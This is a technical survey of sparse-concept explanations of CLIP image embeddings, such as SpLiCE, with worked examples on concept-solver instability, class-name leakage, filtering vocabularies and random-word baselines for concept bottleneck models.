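Yamaguchi and colleagues allow negative weights. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the concept with the largest weight was "NOT maltese dog terrier", ahead of "beige blanket coat" and "white wheaten dog". The dog isn't a Maltese, but countless other things are also absent from the photograph. This one was probably chosen because the other concepts, added together, pointed too far towards small white dogs. The negative weight corrects that sum, but a reader could easily mistake it for an observation about the picture. Banning negative weights seems right for an explanation that people will read as a description,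 even though it makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

### When should a short list exist?

Bhalla and colleagues also worked out conditions under which an image embedding must equal a short weighted list of words. They treat an image as the product of a set of concept strengths, most of which are zero, and of non-semantic detail such as lighting and camera position. They then assume that

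- each image involves only a few concepts;
- the encoders ignore the non-semantic detail;
- embeddings are linear in the concept strengths, so that the embedding of a mixture is the weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts;
- the image and text encoders give the same embedding for the same concepts.

In the proof, linearity makes the image embedding a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Since the encoders agree, each concept's text vector can replace its image vector, and since few concepts are present, the sum has few terms. The proof also assumes that the embedding of a bare word, such as "dog", is the text vector for the concept it names. This fifth assumption is missing from the main list, and an ambiguous word such as "crane" violates it.

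Nobody, including Bhalla and colleagues, thinks that these conditions hold exactly. What matters is how far each is from holding.

**Few concepts.** Bhalla and colleagues do not directly test the assumption that a few concepts can describe an image. It is plausible for a close-up of a butterfly but less so for a crowded street in MS-COCO. It also depends on the vocabulary, because a picture that needs one word from one list may need three from another. Across several datasets, most of the concepts SpLiCE returned were nouns, and the verbs and adjectives had smaller weights. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun often already carries the information in its adjectives. But the sparsity penalty could produce the same pattern by removing small contributions, which would be a particular problem for MIT States.

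SpLiCE's own output contradicts the assumption that the encoder ignores non-semantic detail. One MS-COCO photograph got the concept "macro shot" and another got "blackandwhite bw", so the encoder does record how a picture was taken. The vocabulary happened to have words for these properties, but Bhalla and colleagues think that other non-semantic information, for which there are no words, explains why their rebuilt embeddings are not very close to the originals. It may well contribute, but missing vocabulary and failures of linearity would have the same effect, and their analysis doesn't separate the three.

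Bhalla and colleagues call linearity the most critical condition. To test it, they placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, then embedded the combined image. They looked for the two weights that best rebuilt that embedding from the embeddings of the separate images. For text, they joined two captions.

| Data | Weight of first input | Weight of second input | Cosine of rebuilt and actual embedding |
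|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MS-COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are close to one half, as expected if the embedding of a combination is roughly the average of its parts' embeddings. The cosines are less impressive, since a cosine of 0.76 means that the two parts account for only 58% (0.76²) of the squared length of the combined embedding. Some of that would appear even without linearity, because all image embeddings are somewhat alike before centring. If any two images have a similarity of 0.3, then the best approximation of one image's embedding from those of two unrelated images has weights of 0.23 and a cosine of 0.37. The measured values are well above this, so the test supports approximate linearity, but only for images placed side by side, and combining concepts such as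 "red" and "car" could work differently.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tests that kind of combination on image collections that cover every mix of several properties. One of them, dSprites, varies the shape, colour, size, orientation and position of simple figures. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh averaged the embeddings of all images that share a value of a property, such as all squares, to get one concept vector for that value. Sums of these vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation between images for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline.

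Uselis and colleagues also found that models closer to linear were better at recognising unfamiliar combinations, which suggests that the linear part is useful to the model. But a sum of concepts can't express everything. In one of their examples, a picture of a cat on a person and a picture of a person on a cat contain the same concepts, so a list of words and weights can't show which is on top.

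Some concepts may not be single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges colours, temperatures and days of the week along curved surfaces. Their evidence comes from language models, but if CLIP's image embeddings are arranged similarly, a shade between red and orange may need several atoms that stand for one property.

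The modality gap violates the condition that the image and text encoders be aligned, and centring corrects the gap only on average. If the encoders were perfectly aligned, an image and its caption would have a similarity of 1. Bhalla and colleagues report that, after centring, matching image-caption pairs in MS-COCO are on average less similar than a concept and its negation, so their average similarity is below 0.61. Some shortfall is expected, because a caption leaves out much of what its image shows.

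Together, these results make it plausible that a short list of weighted concepts can closely approximate an embedding, but they don't guarantee that the words on the list are the concepts that produced it.

### Several lists can fit the same embedding

An embedding may have more than one good list. Suppose the earlier example also included the phrase "beach dog", halfway between the two words at (0.707, 0.707). The photograph at (0.8, 0.6) could then be written as 0.8 "dog" plus 0.6 "beach", or as 0.2 "dog" plus 0.85 "beach dog". Both lists have two concepts and no error, but the second has a smaller penalty because its total weight is lower. With λ = 0.1, adding the phrase changes the explanation of the same image from 0.7 "dog" and 0.5 "beach" to 0.14 "dog" and 0.79 "beach dog".

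This follows from having more atoms than dimensions. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, begin from the fact that such a system has infinitely many solutions and ask when the sparsest one is unique. The usual answer depends on mutual coherence, the highest similarity between any two atoms:

μ = max |cᵢ · cⱼ| for i ≠ j

(This μ is a single number and has nothing to do with the image average above.) If an embedding is an exact sum of k atoms, that sum is certain to be the sparsest one when

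μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues take this condition from Donoho and Elad and from Tropp. When it holds, a solver that penalises total weight will find the right atoms. Tropp (2004) proved in *Greed is Good* that matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time, will also find them under the same condition.

A concept vocabulary falls far short of this condition. For ten concepts, μ would have to be below 0.053. SpLiCE's pruning allows similarities of up to 0.9, where the condition covers only explanations with a single concept. Better pruning can't fix this. By the Welch bound, 15,000 vectors in 512 dimensions must include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.043, so even with a perfectly spread dictionary, the guarantee would cover no more than 12 concepts. Such a dictionary would also be useless as a vocabulary, since "dog" and "puppy" would have to be almost unrelated.

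The guarantee covers the worst case, and recovery often succeeds even when the guarantee doesn't apply. An image whose true concepts are "dog", "umbrella" and "snow" may be easy to decompose even if "sofa" and "couch" are hard to tell apart elsewhere in the dictionary. Tropp's paper partly accounts for this by introducing cumulative coherence, which adds up an atom's similarities to a group of other atoms, so that a single close pair doesn't determine the measure by itself.

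Real embeddings are also not exact sums of atoms. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that noise generally makes finding sparse representations unstable, but that the process is stable if the dictionary is favourable and the list is short enough. Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009) give similar guarantees for random noise in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*. The part of an embedding that SpLiCE leaves unexplained is probably not random, because it includes real content that the vocabulary has no word for.

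Near-synonyms can make the concept weights unstable. If "sofa" is at (0.96, 0.28) and "couch" is at (0.96, −0.28), their similarity is 0.84, so pruning keeps both. Two photographs of the same living room could have embeddings (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), with a similarity of 0.98. With λ = 0.1, the first gets 0.64 "sofa" and 0.29 "couch", and the second gets 0.29 "sofa" and 0.64 "couch". The top concept differs between the two photographs, although they show the same room and the total weight is 0.93 in both cases.

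Except in unusual cases such as duplicate atoms, the penalised problem has one best answer, so running the solver again will return the same list. But the best answer can differ a lot after a small change to the image, the image average or the vocabulary. The combined weight of a group of related words is therefore more trustworthy than the weight of any one of them. To find which concepts are stable, a user can decompose several slightly different crops of the same picture and see which words persist.

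### Other ways to choose the words

Solving a separate problem with 15,000 unknowns for each image is slow, so Bhalla and colleagues wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles 1,024 images at once. It keeps two copies of the weights, fits one to the embedding, applies the penalty and the ban on negative values to the other, and pulls the copies together until they match. This took fewer than 1,000 rounds, and the results on CIFAR-100 were about the same as scikit-learn's.

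Yamaguchi and colleagues use a vocabulary of 5.12 million phrases, so they first retrieve the 2,048 phrases most similar to the image, then run the penalised regression on those alone. One image takes about 55 milliseconds, with 5 for retrieval and 49 for regression. Their formula has no centring step, but it allows negative weights, which can cancel the component that all words share.

They also set a much lighter penalty so that over 10% of the retrieved phrases keep a nonzero weight. This leaves more than 200 concepts per image, so the top few that a reader sees are only part of the explanation.

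The regression improves the selection of concepts after retrieval. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested what share of a trained concept bottleneck model's concepts their method could recover from the same list. Averaged over 12 datasets, ranking by similarity alone recovered 59%, regression without a penalty 77%, and regression with the penalty 85%. The penalty also reduced repetition, lowering the average similarity among the top ten concepts from 0.74 to 0.56.

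However, regression can't select a phrase that retrieval has missed. Retrieval compares each phrase with the whole image, so for a photograph of a kitchen with a small dog, variations on "kitchen" could take up many of the 2,048 places. A larger vocabulary contains more such variations. SpLiCE avoids this risk by considering every word at once.

Matching pursuit builds the list one concept at a time. In the non-negative version that Gentile and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks the concept with the highest dot product with the remainder, the part of the embedding not yet explained. It then refits the weights of all the concepts chosen so far, computes the new remainder and repeats. For the photograph at (0.8, 0.6) with the original two-word vocabulary, it picks "dog", is left with (0, 0.6) and then picks "beach". The final weights are 0.8 and 0.6, with no shrinkage. The user sets the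 number of concepts directly, which is easier than searching for a suitable λ. But the algorithm never removes a concept, so a poor early choice stays on the list.

Gentile and colleagues found that this method rebuilt their vectors well but often returned unrelated concepts. Simply taking the most similar concepts had the opposite problem, since the lists were consistent but covered only part of the meaning. Their own algorithm, COMP, changes the score by which each new concept is chosen:

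score = (similarity to the remainder) + λ × (average similarity to the concepts already chosen)

Here λ controls how strongly the algorithm prefers related concepts. The experiments used values from 0.2 to 0.4, and GPT-5-mini rated how well the concepts in each list belonged together. COMP's lists were more consistent than those of ordinary matching pursuit, and their reconstructions were still close. One COMP list consisted of "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley".

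That list is easy to read, but it uses five entries for one idea. Gentile and colleagues were explaining directions inside CLIP's attention heads, and each direction may well stand for a single theme. Photographs often contain unrelated things. If a picture shows a dog, a red umbrella and a parked lorry, a preference for related concepts would favour three words for "dog" over the umbrella and the lorry. For image embeddings, the extra term would need testing against human captions before anyone relied on it.

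## Checking whether class names do the explaining

If the vocabulary contains "tiger", a good decomposition of a CIFAR-100 image of a tiger will probably rank "tiger" first. The word is correct and helps to reconstruct the embedding, but it is also the class name, so the explanation amounts to "this is a tiger because it is a tiger". To find out how often this happens, a researcher has to decide which concepts reveal the class and measure how much each prediction depends on them.

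### How class information gets into an explanation

The plainest case is a vocabulary that contains the class name itself, as a general one probably does for most of CIFAR-100's everyday names.

A vocabulary that omits a class name may still contain a synonym, sub-type or broader term that can stand in for it, such as "puppy" for "dog" or "vehicle" for "automobile".

A language model may also have generated the list from the class names. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the name of each class and asked for the features most important for recognising it, things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Even if no entry contains a class name, each is on the list because it is associated with a class.

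A classifier trained on concept scores can also pick up class information that has nothing to do with the words. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random words gave about the same accuracy as real concepts. Unlike the other three problems, this one doesn't come from the vocabulary, so editing the vocabulary can't fix it.

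### What the solver does with a class name

The earlier photograph is at (0.8, 0.6), with "dog" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1). Suppose its class is "retriever", and someone adds that word to the vocabulary as an atom at the same point as the photograph. With λ = 0.1, the solver now returns "retriever" alone, with a weight of 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, for a total of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the old list of 0.7 "dog" and 0.5 "beach".

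The optimality condition lets a concept stay off the list only if its dot product with the unexplained remainder is at most λ. Here the remainder is (0.08, 0.06). Its dot product is 0.1 with "retriever", 0.08 with "dog" and 0.06 with "beach", so both of the old words stay off the list, even though the photograph still shows a beach.

Real text atoms lie much further from image embeddings. Even after centring, an MS-COCO photograph and its own caption have an average similarity below 0.61, so a class name will rarely clear the whole list. To see what it does instead, let the class name have similarity a to the image, and let another word have similarity b to the image and ρ to the class name. If the class name is alone on the list, its weight is a − λ, and the other word joins only if

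b > λ + (a − λ)ρ

Suppose λ = 0.2 and a = 0.4 for a photograph of a cat beside an umbrella. "Whiskers", which has a similarity of 0.5 to "cat", is selected only if b > 0.3. Without "cat" in the vocabulary, the threshold would be 0.2. "Umbrella" is unrelated to "cat", so its threshold is 0.2 in both cases. A class name therefore tends to exclude the parts and attributes that could have explained the prediction, while unrelated background objects remain.

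### The class word's share of the score

Since the score for a class prompt t is a sum with one term per concept, the share that comes from the class word is

share = w₁(c₁·t) / [w₁(c₁·t) + w₂(c₂·t) + …]

where concept 1 is the class word. These illustrative figures are for a photograph of a dog on a lawn:

| Concept | Weight | Similarity to the "dog" prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
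| "grass" | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "ball" | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

"Dog" contributes 0.27 out of 0.29, or 93%. The explanation lists three concepts, but the prediction depends almost entirely on one.

Removing "dog" from the vocabulary and solving again may change little. If "puppy" takes its place with a weight of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.8, and the other two words keep their weights, "puppy" contributes 0.20 out of 0.22, or 91%, compared with 93% for "dog". The calculation should therefore include near-synonyms, but the result then depends on the similarity cut-off the researcher chooses. If the share covers all words with a similarity above 0.85 to the prompt, it falls from 93% to zero when "puppy" replaces "dog". With a cut-off of 0.75, it falls only to 91%. Reporting the share at several cut-offs would show how much the result depends on this choice.

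SpLiCE also adds the average image embedding back before it classifies. This embedding contributes to every class's score but doesn't belong to any concept, so it should have its own line in the calculation. If some concepts have a negative similarity to the prompt, the class word's share can exceed 100%.

A prediction also depends on the second-placed class. Suppose that class is "wolf", and the three concepts have similarities of 0.75, 0.1 and 0 to its prompt. Multiplying each concept's weight by the difference between its similarities to the two class prompts gives 0.045 for "dog", 0 for "grass" and 0.01 for "ball". "Dog" accounts for 82% of the lead over "wolf" and "ball" for 18%, although "ball" made up only 3% of the score. Context concepts such as "ball" can therefore matter more to a close decision than their share of the score suggests.

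EZPC, the method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, multiplies the image's score on each concept by the class name's score on the same concept. These products add up exactly to the score that decides the class, so a user could find any group of concepts' share of that score by adding up the group's products.

### Deleting the word from a finished explanation

Another way to measure how much predictions depend on a word is to remove it and see which predictions change. Bhalla and colleagues did this on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, by setting any weight on "eyewear" or "glasses" to zero.

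| Method | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Classifier trained on the concept weights | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The SpLiCE paper presents these accuracies as evidence that the method can remove one kind of information and leave another nearly intact. The results also show how heavily the glasses predictions relied on two words that name the attribute.

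Deleting a word's weight from a finished decomposition shows how much the current explanation depends on that word, but not whether the vocabulary has a substitute. Testing for a substitute requires removing the word before solving. In the dog example, deleting the weight on "dog" leaves a score of 0.02, but removing "dog" from the vocabulary leaves 0.22 because the solver can then choose "puppy". A second run on CelebA without the two words might likewise bring in "spectacles" or "sunglasses", so accuracy might fall much less.

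### SpLiCE with and without ImageNet's class names

When Bhalla and colleagues added ImageNet's class names to their dictionary, zero-shot accuracy increased significantly.

The class names may have raised accuracy by supplying content that the vocabulary lacked, since its closest concept to a red-breasted merganser was probably "duck". The increase may also come from how classes are scored. The atom for a class name points in nearly the same direction as the prompt that contains the name, so any decomposition that includes the atom automatically gets a high score for that class. The increase in accuracy doesn't show how much each effect contributed. One way to separate them would be to add the names of breeds and species that are not ImageNet classes. If those names also raised accuracy, the vocabulary did lack content.

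The original vocabulary also contained class names. "Tiger" is an ImageNet class and a common enough word to be on the list, while "American Staffordshire terrier" is too long. Classes with short, common names therefore have an advantage unrelated to how well the encoder recognises them. This advantage also affects comparisons between datasets, because nearly all of CIFAR-100's class names could be in the vocabulary, but many of ImageNet's could not.

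SpLiCE seems to lose accuracy when its vocabulary lacks most of the class names. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports a combined accuracy of 0.070 for SpLiCE, compared with 0.474 for CLIP and 0.465 for EZPC. EZPC had the advantage of using concepts from lists that GPT-3 wrote from the class names, and of training on 80% of the classes. Missing names can't be the whole explanation, because SpLiCE also did badly on CIFAR-100 in the same comparison, with 0.270 against CLIP's 0.408. The comparison used an older encoder and SpLiCE's default settings, which may not have suited it.

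The best evidence that SpLiCE can do without class names comes from descriptions like the one it gave for curly-coated retrievers: "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider such descriptions perfect. For Dalmatians, SpLiCE returned concepts related to dogs and to black and white spots.

These examples are less independent of the labels than they look. "Retriever dog" contains half of the class name, and "poodle" is part of three other ImageNet class names (toy, miniature and standard poodle). The description of digital clocks is more independent of the label, since "lcd display" and "countdown" distinguish them from analogue clocks without repeating any part of the name.

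### Counting the names in a vocabulary

Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many class names their vocabulary contains. Class names are easy to count in any published list, but the count should treat "aquarium_fish" and "aquarium fish" as the same name and match plurals with singulars. It should also include a record of partial names, such as "retriever".

The vocabulary has no entries longer than two words, which rules out many ImageNet class names but none from CIFAR-100 or MS-COCO's 80 object categories. For MIT States, counting only complete labels would understate the overlap, because the vocabulary could contain "mossy" and "branch" as single words even if it doesn't contain "mossy branch". For CelebA, the deletion experiment shows that the vocabulary has at least one direct name for the glasses attribute.

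### Is a class name a good explanation?

Oikarinen and colleagues remove class names because having the output classes among the concepts "would defeat the purpose of an explanation". *CEIR* (2023) instead keeps class-related concepts and tags them with the class label to make its concept vectors more representative.

The disagreement makes sense because the methods have different purposes. Oikarinen and colleagues build classifiers and want to know why an image received its label. *CEIR* learns general representations of images, and a class name is often the best single word for what an image contains. SpLiCE has both uses, so neither rule always suits it.

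A description of a picture from CIFAR-100's "woman" class should include the word "woman". The class's common concepts also include "swimwear" and "bra", and when Bhalla and colleagues checked the 600 pictures, they found at least 70 that showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. Here the class labels identified the pictures of women, but in an unlabeled collection, an auditor would need both "woman" and "swimwear" in the decompositions to notice the connection.

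The concept "woman" doesn't explain the label, and "swimwear" is more informative because it suggests a possible shortcut. But deleting "woman" from the vocabulary could make the explanation misleading. The encoder has probably learned to recognise women directly. Without the word, the solver has to represent that content with "lady", "girl" or items of clothing, and clothes may then seem more important to the prediction than they are.

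For an ImageNet photograph of a red-breasted merganser, "duck" is correct but incomplete, and adding the species name would improve the description. But a birdwatcher who asks why the model chose this species would rather hear about the shaggy crest and thin red bill. SpLiCE rarely returns such details, since most of its concepts are nouns. Without the species name, the remaining words may fit a mallard equally well, and then the explanation can't account for the choice between the two.

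Removing the class name "woman" leaves so many substitutes that the explanation can still be circular. "Red-breasted merganser" may have so few substitutes that, without it, the explanation no longer contains enough information to identify the class.

A user study by Bhalla and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Participants saw 20 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with the six most important concepts from each of two methods. They rated SpLiCE's concepts significantly higher for relevance to the image and for informativeness than those from two other methods, including Oikarinen and colleagues' method. Participants also rated relevance to the model's prediction, but Bhalla and colleagues don't list this among the significant differences. This pattern would fit the idea that class names help more with description than with explanation, but the evidence is weak because the methods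 differ in many other ways.

### What changes when a filter removes the names

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their class-name filter by switching it off. The filter deletes any concept whose similarity to any class name is above 0.85, using a combined score from CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder.

GPT-3 produced 177 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100. The filter removed ten of them, including "a cat", "a horse", "car" and "cars". It also removed "animal" for being too close to "dog", and "truck driver" for being too close to "truck". Neither simply repeats a class name, since "animal" applies to several classes and a truck driver is a person.

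| Filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| All except the class-name filter | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |

The filter costs half a point on CIFAR-10. The difference on ImageNet is 0.04 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

This seems to conflict with SpLiCE's results, where adding ImageNet's class names made a clear difference. The results probably differ because Oikarinen and colleagues train a classifier on the concept scores. If "car" is removed, the classifier can learn to identify cars from another combination of concepts, whether or not their meanings relate to cars. SpLiCE's zero-shot predictions don't involve this training, so they depend more directly on which words are available. For a trained classifier, stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence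 that the class names were unimportant.

The filters changed which concepts had the largest weights. In a CIFAR-10 model without any filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which are just other names for the class. With all the filters on, the largest were on "four wheels" and "a steering wheel".

The second explanation is more informative if it is true. But CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a steering wheel is hard to see from outside a car even in a sharp photograph, so the "steering wheel" score may respond to cars in general. If so, the filter has removed the word "car" from the explanation without removing the class information, and the first explanation was more accurate, though circular.

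### What each filter misses and what it costs

| Filter | Example of what it misses | Example of a useful word it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a class name | "puppy" for "dog" | "sea" in a picture of a shark |
| Any word shared with a class name | "puppy" for "dog" | "poodle" for a curly-coated retriever |
| Text similarity above 0.85 | "a poodle" for "miniature poodle" | "animal" |
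| WordNet synonyms, sub-types and broader terms | "casio g" for "digital watch" | "bird" for a merganser |

Exact matching is the easiest filter to reproduce, but it can remove words that are useful for describing other classes. In CIFAR-100, it would remove the class names "sea", "cloud", "road", "forest" and "mountain", which are also the backgrounds of many pictures in other classes. It would also remove "orange", a class of fruit, from descriptions of orange objects.

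Some versions go further and discard every concept that contains a class name, as Wang and Paschke (2026) do in *Concept Flow Models*. This removes "black tiger" as well as "tiger", but keeps "retriever dog" because it does not contain the full class name "curly-coated retriever". If such a search ignores word boundaries, the class "man" also removes "mane", and "ray" removes "gray".

Similarity thresholds can catch synonyms, but their results depend on the text encoder. The filter used by Oikarinen and colleagues did not remove "a poodle", which was among the leading concepts for a picture that one of their ImageNet models classified as a miniature poodle. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.9 for chest X-rays, with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. Cut-offs for different encoders are not comparable. In the encoder that Bhalla and colleagues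 used, even a word and its negation had an average similarity of 0.87, so a cut-off of 0.85 would remove many words that aren't synonyms of a class name.

WordNet gives a builder more control because it records how two words are related. The builder could remove a class name's synonyms and sub-types but keep broader terms, so that a merganser can still be described as a "duck". This is convenient for ImageNet, whose class names come from WordNet. For other datasets, someone would have to match each class name to the right WordNet sense, and WordNet lacks most brands.

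A narrower filter removes only the names of the class the model predicted. "Sea" would then be available for a shark but not for a picture classified as "sea", and "poodle" would be available for a curly-coated retriever. This filter needs no true labels, because the prediction can come from the original embedding. But the vocabulary would differ from image to image, so the concept lists would be unsuitable for comparing how often concepts occur in different classes or datasets.

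### Keeping names out of generated lists

When a language model writes the vocabulary, the builder can ask it to avoid class names. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write 25 concepts for each class, each two or three words long and free of class names and obvious synonyms. They then removed concepts that shared a word with the class name, but kept some that contained a visual attribute such as a colour or material.

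The next step ranked the remaining concepts by their similarity to the average embedding of up to 100 pictures of the class, where pictures were available. This works against the filter, because the words closest to a class's pictures are often near-synonyms of its name, which the filter is meant to exclude.

"Ambulance text" still appears among their concepts for ambulances. It contains the class name, but many ambulances have the word painted on them, and Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings can prioritize written text over objects. A rule that removed concepts containing the class name would therefore hide a real reason for the prediction.

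Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, left class names out of the descriptions and pooled the descriptions of all ImageNet classes into one list of 4,229. Pooling loosens the connection between a description and the class that prompted it. For example, "can be hung from a tree" came from the class "swing", but after pooling it could also describe a monkey. The list still reflects ImageNet's classes, so it is not task-agnostic for ImageNet, and it may lack descriptions needed for a dataset with very different classes.

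De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 name the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, using example pictures. They tell it not to use class names, and make it try again if it does. This rule changes only the label, so a direction that responds to every picture of one bird species still detects that species, even if it is named "red bird with a crest".

Treating each concept name as a hypothesis to test partly addresses this problem. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures, and a new detector is trained on those answers. If "red bird with a crest" also fits pictures of other species, training pushes the new detector to respond to those pictures too. But if the name fits only one species in the dataset, the detector can still recognise the species rather than the colour and crest.

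### Reporting results both ways

A full vocabulary is better for description, and a filtered one is often better for explaining a prediction, so a study that makes both kinds of claim should report results for both. The most useful comparison would test the same images with three vocabularies: the full list, the list without exact class names, and the list without class names, their synonyms or their sub-types. For each, the study should report the accuracy, the class word's share of the score, and the share from related words.

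In the dog example, accuracy might stay the same when "puppy" replaces "dog", but the 91% share would show that the explanation is still nearly as circular. If accuracy drops sharply, as it might for the merganser, the vocabulary probably had no good substitute for the name. Publishing the removed words would let readers check whether the filter also took out "sea", "animal" or "poodle".

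## Testing against random and irrelevant vocabularies

Removing class names shows how much a method depends on those particular words. A stronger test replaces the whole vocabulary with random or irrelevant words and runs the method again. If the score falls sharply, the original concepts were contributing something. For many concept bottleneck models the score stays the same, so it isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful, even if their names look sensible.

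### Why any words will do in a linear model

In the label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues, one linear layer turns an image's embedding f into concept scores, and a second linear layer turns those scores into class scores:

class scores = W₂(W₁f) = (W₂W₁)f

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the whole model is a single linear classifier applied to the embedding. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

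Suppose W is the best linear classifier for these embeddings. Each row of W₁ is the direction for one concept. If the rows span the embedding space, meaning that every point in it is a weighted sum of them, then some W₂ makes W₂W₁ equal to W. For embeddings with 512 numbers, spanning the space takes 512 independent directions, and 512 random directions are almost certainly independent.

For the photograph at (0.8, 0.6), a classifier that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives 0.2. Suppose the concepts are two random strings, "yeoxs" at (1, 0) and "hboxpfschan" at (0.6, 0.8). The photograph scores 0.8 on the first and 0.96 on the second. With weights of 1.75 and −1.25, the result is 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, the same as the classifier's. These weights reproduce the classifier for every embedding, and "yeoxs" would appear in the explanation as the reason for the prediction.

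Tapli and colleagues tested random and irrelevant vocabularies on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One vocabulary contained 2,500 random strings of lower-case letters, and another used words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Linear models reached over 85% accuracy with either. The leading concepts in one Roman law explanation were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

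An earlier paper, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), made up concepts from one to five random English words and compared them with GPT-3's descriptions on the bird dataset CUB. With 512 concepts, the random words were as accurate as the descriptions, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64, as expected, since 64 directions cover only a small part of the embedding space. According to De Santis and colleagues, random words can match real concepts once the number of concepts reaches about half the number of embedding dimensions. Task-agnostic vocabularies are usually far larger than that, so a classifier trained on all their scores would probably do well whatever words they contained.

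### Does a non-linear layer fix it?

Tapli and colleagues propose putting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers in the part of the model that computes concept scores. That part learns to predict the similarity that SAIL, a vision-language model, computes between each image and concept. With this change, using random strings as the vocabulary lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, and results varied more from run to run. Accuracy in this model therefore does depend on the vocabulary.

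The change lowers accuracy with relevant concepts from 87.96% to 82.27%. Tapli and colleagues recover some of the loss by training the model to imitate a linear classifier that takes the embedding directly as input, which raises accuracy to 85.56%. The classifier itself reaches 91.30%. They caution that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

A drop of 25 points from about 85% leaves about 60%, whereas guessing would give 1%, so much of the accuracy still doesn't depend on relevant concepts. One reason is that the last layer before the concept scores and the classifier after them are both linear, so they still merge into one layer. (The paper's abstract places the non-linear layer after the concept scores, which would prevent this, but its method section places it before them.) The vocabulary affects accuracy because training shapes the features before the merged layers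 to predict the concept scores.

Scores for nonsense words can also be informative. The text encoder assigns a vector even to "hboxpfschan", and an image's similarity to that vector measures something about the image. Enough of these measurements can determine most of SAIL's image embedding. Tapli and colleagues write that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concept space, but this does not require the concepts to be meaningful.

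### Scores that carry more than their names

Information leakage can occur even when every concept is relevant and correctly named, because a concept's exact score can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, use four clusters of points to show that exact concept scores can reveal the class even when knowing whether the concept is true doesn't. The concept is true for the upper two clusters and false for the lower two. Each pair contains one cluster from class A and one from class B, so a yes-or-no answer doesn't help to predict the class. The exact score does help, because the classes alternate A, B, A, B from bottom to top. A classifier got 86% right from exact scores and 50% when the scores were rounded to yes or no.

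They also repeated a test with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "3" and "4", but the data contained no 3s or 4s, so both concepts were false for every picture. The model should have done no better than guessing, but it got 67% right with exact scores and 51% with rounded ones.

Lockhart and colleagues conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that weaker leakage still occurs with yes-or-no concepts. The 2025 paper's claim seems right for large vocabularies, because hundreds of yes-or-no answers can together identify a class even if each answer alone gives little information about it.

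One measure of leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than the concept's true value does. By this measure, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for one that represents each concept as a vector. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicted the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the class.

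In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use real but irrelevant concepts as a control. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's predicted values for the same concepts. If the predicted values work better, they must contain information about the class that the true values lack. The researchers average this advantage over all lengths of the list and rescale it to get a leakage score with a maximum of 1.

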